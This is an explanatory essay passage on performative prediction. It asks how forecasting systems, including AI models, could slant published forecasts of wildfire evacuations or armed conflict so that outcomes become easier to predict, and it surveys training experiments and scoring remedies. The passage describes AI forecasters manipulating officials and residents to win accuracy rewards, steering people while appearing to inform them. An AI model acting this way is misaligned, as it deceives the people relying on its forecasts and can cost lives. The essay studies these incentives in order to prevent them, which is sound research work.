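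A model trained once on old fires can't be rewarded for influencing people, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. A system will normally choose forecasts for their effects only if it has some knowledge of how people will respond and its training rewards the more predictable outcomes that follow.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways this could happen unintentionally. A system might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy, and continue to do so once it knows its forecasts affect events. Developers or customers might also keep whichever models score best.

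Selecting models by their scores can have this effect even if no model has information about its influence. Suppose two companies sell evacuation models to towns like the one above, and one model happens to forecast 5% where the other forecasts 70%. If the towns renew their contracts for the model with the lower error, the company whose model forecasts 5% will take over the market, and fewer people will evacuate.

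*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of selection in very simple settings. In one test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable in the next round. The model could therefore reduce its later error by making a larger one now.

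Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never learned to make the bad prediction. The researchers then kept the same measure of error but added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad prediction.

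Ordinary training isn't always safe either. In a second test, a program played a game against its own previous move. It was meant to maximize only its reward in the current round, but cooperating improved its reward in the next one. Q-learning, a common learning method, settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though the training involved no population of programs and no selection among them. The researchers think this happened because the program's moves were correlated from one round to the next, which made cooperation look better than it was.

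The researchers also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the readers' interests changed faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The simulation shows that a change in training can increase these effects on readers, but not how strong they are on a real news site, because the researchers built them in.

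Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the models among several copies of each environment, so that if one model made its environment easier to predict, another model would benefit. This mostly worked in the two simple tests, but not in the news simulation. An agency could similarly rotate evacuation models among counties. Rotation alone would not fix the problem if one county's warnings affected its neighbors.

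No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a current language model will slant a forecast to make it more accurate. Asking a model whether it would is unlikely to help. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' predictions about their own behavior with what they did in nine evaluations, and found a correlation of only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their behavior just as well. Training a model further on its own record taught it to make some narrow self-predictions, but also changed the behavior it was predicting.

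A model can steer people without understanding itself, however. The only information it needs is that officials will publish its forecast and how residents tend to react, and a language model's instructions could include both. Whether to reward accurate forecasts will matter more if developers follow *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes training these models on forecasting at a large scale and predicts that their influence on decisions will grow as they improve.

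### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

One way to remove the system's incentive to influence outcomes is to score only forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. The system makes a forecast for every fire, but a few forecasts, chosen at random, are kept secret until the fire is over. Only those count toward its score, so it gains nothing by influencing people with the others.

Scoring only sealed forecasts, which nobody sees until after the event, works in principle, but it is slow and may be dangerous. If a county had a major fire every two years and sealed one forecast in 100, it would score one major-fire forecast every 200 years on average. Officials would also have to manage that fire without the forecast. And the system would learn to predict what happens when nobody sees its forecast, while officials about to publish one need to know what will happen once people see it.

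An agency could run a second model in secret while officials use the first, and score every forecast from the second without depriving anyone of a warning. But those scores would measure the second model's accuracy while the public was responding to the first, and they might not hold once the second replaced it. In an online discussion, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, one participant doubted that training only on cases where forecasts have no effect could produce the right behavior in cases where they do.

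Another proposal lets the system reason about its influence without rewarding it for using that influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design in which the consequences of a system's forecasts are never used to train it. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this consequence-invariant training. The system could work out what would happen if officials published a forecast of 5% or 70%, but it would not be rewarded for choosing the one that made the outcome easier to predict. A separate program would look for a forecast that remains accurate after it is published, or as close to accurate as possible.

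The condition is demanding because it also forbids selecting the system for the effects of its own deployment. A county would violate it by keeping whichever model had the lowest error last season. The condition also doesn't determine which forecast to publish when several would each come true if published. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI may be free to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

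A model rewarded only for accuracy can settle on a forecast that comes true but leaves everyone worse off. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies groups in which everyone benefits if enough people help, but each person would rather leave the work to others. Suppose ten neighbors need five helpers to clear brush before a fire, and everyone trusts a public forecast of who will help. Each person helps only if the forecast shows exactly four others helping. If it names five helpers, those five turn up and the forecast comes true. If it names eight, everyone assumes the job is covered and nobody comes. After retraining, the model forecasts that nobody will help, and it stays accurate while the brush goes uncleared.

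About three-quarters of the possible starting forecasts in this example lead to nobody helping, even though no system is trying to influence anyone. Góis and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining for accuracy can, with high probability, lead to the worst outcome for the group. It would be better to show officials every forecast that could come true and let them openly choose which to publish.

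### Forecasts for each possible action

If a forecast affects the outcome only by influencing what officials do, forecasting separately for each action removes one difficulty, because each action then has a single correct forecast. But a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may still mislead officials about which action to take.

Suppose a town has two roads out. Half of the families will escape before the fire arrives if officials send everyone north, and a quarter will if they send everyone south. Officials choose whichever road has the higher forecast escape rate. The two figures come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from earlier work.

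| | Forecast for north | Forecast for south | Officials choose | Families who escape | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | North | 50% | 0.25 |
| Misleading | 20% | 25% | South | 25% | 0.19 |

The misleading forecaster scores better because the outcome on the south road is easier to predict. Since nobody went north, the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated in the agency's records.

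Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. Their solution is to score only how wrong a forecast was, leaving out how unpredictable the outcome was. With n similar cases in which officials took the same action, and a share s in which the event happened, they estimate the error as

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

If officials publish 70% and 68 of 100 households leave, the estimate is 0.0004 − 0.0022, or about −0.002. A single estimate can be negative, but the average for a correct forecast is zero whether the forecast is 5% or 70%. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by making people more predictable.

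This method is probably the best scoring remedy for an agency with plenty of data, but few agencies have that. It needs independent cases, and 100 households fleeing one fire are not independent. It also doesn't reward honest forecasts about the road that officials don't choose. Officials could fix this by sometimes choosing a road at random, but that would send some families the worse way.

### Competition between forecasters

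Hudson's solution is to score each forecaster on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If a forecaster persuades officials to choose the more predictable road, its rivals' accuracy rises as much as its own, so its score doesn't improve.

In the two-road example, suppose two forecasters both give the misleading forecast. They have the same error, so each scores zero. If one switches to the honest 50% for the north road, and officials act on the most favorable forecast they receive, everyone goes north. The honest forecaster's expected error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.09. Hudson proved that, when both forecasters know the true probabilities, officials always end up choosing the best action. He also proved that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't favor particular outcomes, can achieve this.

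He tested the idea on small neural networks, with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training rewarded networks for influencing the decision. Without competition, their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Both accuracy and results kept improving when the networks competed. Competition also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned, faster than removing the reward for it did.

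These were toy problems, and real forecasters don't know the true probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Competition between similar models can still discourage manipulation, and Hudson's experiments used two versions of the same network. But if both models underestimate a fire in the same way, neither loses points to the other, and their agreement may give officials false confidence.

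Hudson's proof also assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the officials' choice. If residents read the forecasts themselves, a forecaster could gain by steering them away from the outcome its rival predicted. The list of actions also has to be detailed, because "order an evacuation" doesn't specify when to send the order or which roads to use, and a forecast could influence those decisions too.

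### Rewarding the outcome

An agency could instead reward the forecaster for good results. In the example with two roads, a forecaster rewarded according to how many families escape would get the highest reward if officials chose north. But many different false forecasts could lead them to choose north, such as 90% for north and 10% for south. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a reward for accuracy that is too small for the forecaster to gain by steering officials to the worse road.

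For instance, the reward could be the share of families who escape plus a fifth of an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The expected reward would then be 0.65 for the honest forecaster and 0.41 for the misleading one. To set such a reward, the agency would need to know roughly how much better the best action is and put a value on every result it cares about. If the agency counted only escapes, the system would favor evacuating the town on every windy day.

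The problem is larger when residents respond directly to the forecast. A system rewarded when people leave would then get more reward by frightening them, whether or not its forecasts were accurate. It would be steering people while appearing to inform them. The learned heat-alert policies are also designed to achieve an outcome, but they recommend alerts, which nobody mistakes for a measurement of risk. If an agency wants software to achieve an outcome, the software should openly recommend actions, and the agency should get its probabilities from a separate system.

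### May a forecaster exaggerate to save lives?

Human forecasters face the same temptation. Suppose a fire has a 20% chance of reaching a neighborhood tonight. The forecaster thinks everyone should leave but expects many people to ignore a 20% forecast, so they publish 60% instead.

*Performative paternalism* (Ortmann 2025) discusses this kind of choice, starting from a dispute about COVID-19 models. Van Basshuysen and colleagues argued that a model could be valuable because its alarming predictions led people to prevent the cases it predicted. They thought scientists should credit a model for this only afterward, and shouldn't choose one for its effect on the public. Winsberg and Harvard replied that influencing people is "never a legitimate purpose for a model."

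Ortmann identifies four wrongs that such influence can involve. In the wildfire example, they would be:

- The forecaster pretends to report a risk while trying to change what people do.
- The forecaster makes a decision that belongs to officials or residents.
- The published number misrepresents the fire.
- Some residents would disagree that leaving is worth the cost, and the forecaster overrides them.

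Exaggerating the risk to get people to evacuate is paternalistic, because the forecaster decides what is good for them without their consent. This objection is strongest where evacuating is itself dangerous. A family caring for someone on a ventilator might reasonably wait at a 20% risk and leave at 60%. If the forecaster says 60% when the risk is 20%, the family can't make that choice, and the move could kill the patient.

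Ortmann nevertheless thinks that influencing people can be justified. If it is open and authorized, as when a government asks economists to design an auction, it needn't be paternalistic at all. For cases where it is, he gives this argument:

1. If a model is already influencing events, scientists can keep using it, say nothing, or replace it.
2. Each of these choices affects events.
3. Each is a choice made for other people without their consent.
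4. Scientists have to choose one, so at least one must be justified.

Ortmann gives the example of a climate change model in which every country gains by continuing to emit. If governments believe the model and give up on cooperation, their doing so may help make it true. He argues that scientists could then prefer a more hopeful model that fits the evidence equally well.

The fourth step is questionable because having to choose doesn't guarantee that any option is right. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support publishing 60% when the risk is 20%. The climate models are alternatives that the evidence can't decide between, much like the 5% and 70% forecasts that would each come true. Ortmann's argument is a good reason to publish 70% in that town, but the exaggerated fire forecast is false, and publishing it doesn't make the fire more likely to arrive.

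Ortmann also considers whether scientists could avoid the problem by disclosing what they are doing, but he says this isn't always possible, for example in a short summary for policymakers. An evacuation message, however, has room to say that the chance is one in five and that officials want everyone to leave because staying could be fatal.

The objection that exaggerated forecasts erode trust depends on whether people find out. If forecasters published a 60% risk for each of ten fires when the true risk was 20%, about two would arrive. If the 60% forecasts were accurate, two or fewer would arrive only about 1% of the time, so anyone who kept a record would become suspicious. Ten such fires could take decades to occur in one town, but a leaked email could reveal the exaggeration much sooner. The evidence on false alarms suggests that honest mistakes have modest effects on how people respond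 to warnings, but it doesn't show how people react to deliberate deception.

Lost trust doesn't always outweigh the benefits of exaggeration. Góis and colleagues simulated people who stopped believing inaccurate forecasts, and still found a way to raise the group's welfare with some loss of accuracy. The stronger argument against exaggerating is that officials can usually act honestly by ordering an evacuation at a 20% risk, or at 2% if the cost-loss rule supports it, without changing the number. Exaggeration could save lives only among people who would ignore both the order and the true risk but respond to an exaggerated risk.

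### Forecasts of armed conflict

Forecasts of war can also influence what they predict. A warning of an attack might bring in peacekeepers who prevent it, or lead one side to strike first. Suppose two hostile groups both arm themselves when they expect fighting, so that a forecast of either a 5% or a 70% chance of violence would be accurate if published. A system rewarded for accuracy would again publish 5%, which here makes peace likely. But if the higher forecast were 98%, the system would publish that instead and help start a war. As with evacuations, rewarding accuracy does not reliably lead to good outcomes.

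Conflict forecasters have more data than evacuation planners. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) forecast deaths one month ahead in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024, or roughly 600 forecasts a year. Models that used only a country's recent deaths did as well as or better than models that also used wealth, population and type of government. The researchers attribute this to feedback within conflicts, as armed groups retaliate, regroup and adapt to recent events.

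This is evidence that fighters respond to recent violence, but it doesn't show that they respond to published forecasts. It suggests a cautious way to build a forecaster, because a simple formula based on past deaths can't search for the forecast with the most useful effect. An agency could still select such formulas for their influence by keeping whichever scored best. The method is also little use in a country that has been peaceful for years, where a warning might matter most.

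Some lessons from emergency warnings also apply to conflict forecasting. Forecasters should record who saw each forecast and when, and should make separate forecasts for actions such as sending peacekeepers. Separating the hazard from the response is much harder in a war, because the people who create the danger may read the forecast and respond to it. A wildfire does not react to the forecast, so an agency can often score its arrival separately from what residents do.

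Publishing everything is also riskier in armed conflict than in a wildfire. Residents and officials in a wildfire mostly want the same thing, but an armed group could use a forecast to learn where its enemy expects an attack and then strike somewhere else. Exaggeration is more dangerous too, because an inflated forecast of an attack could persuade the expected target to attack first, while an inflated wildfire forecast can cause a needless evacuation.
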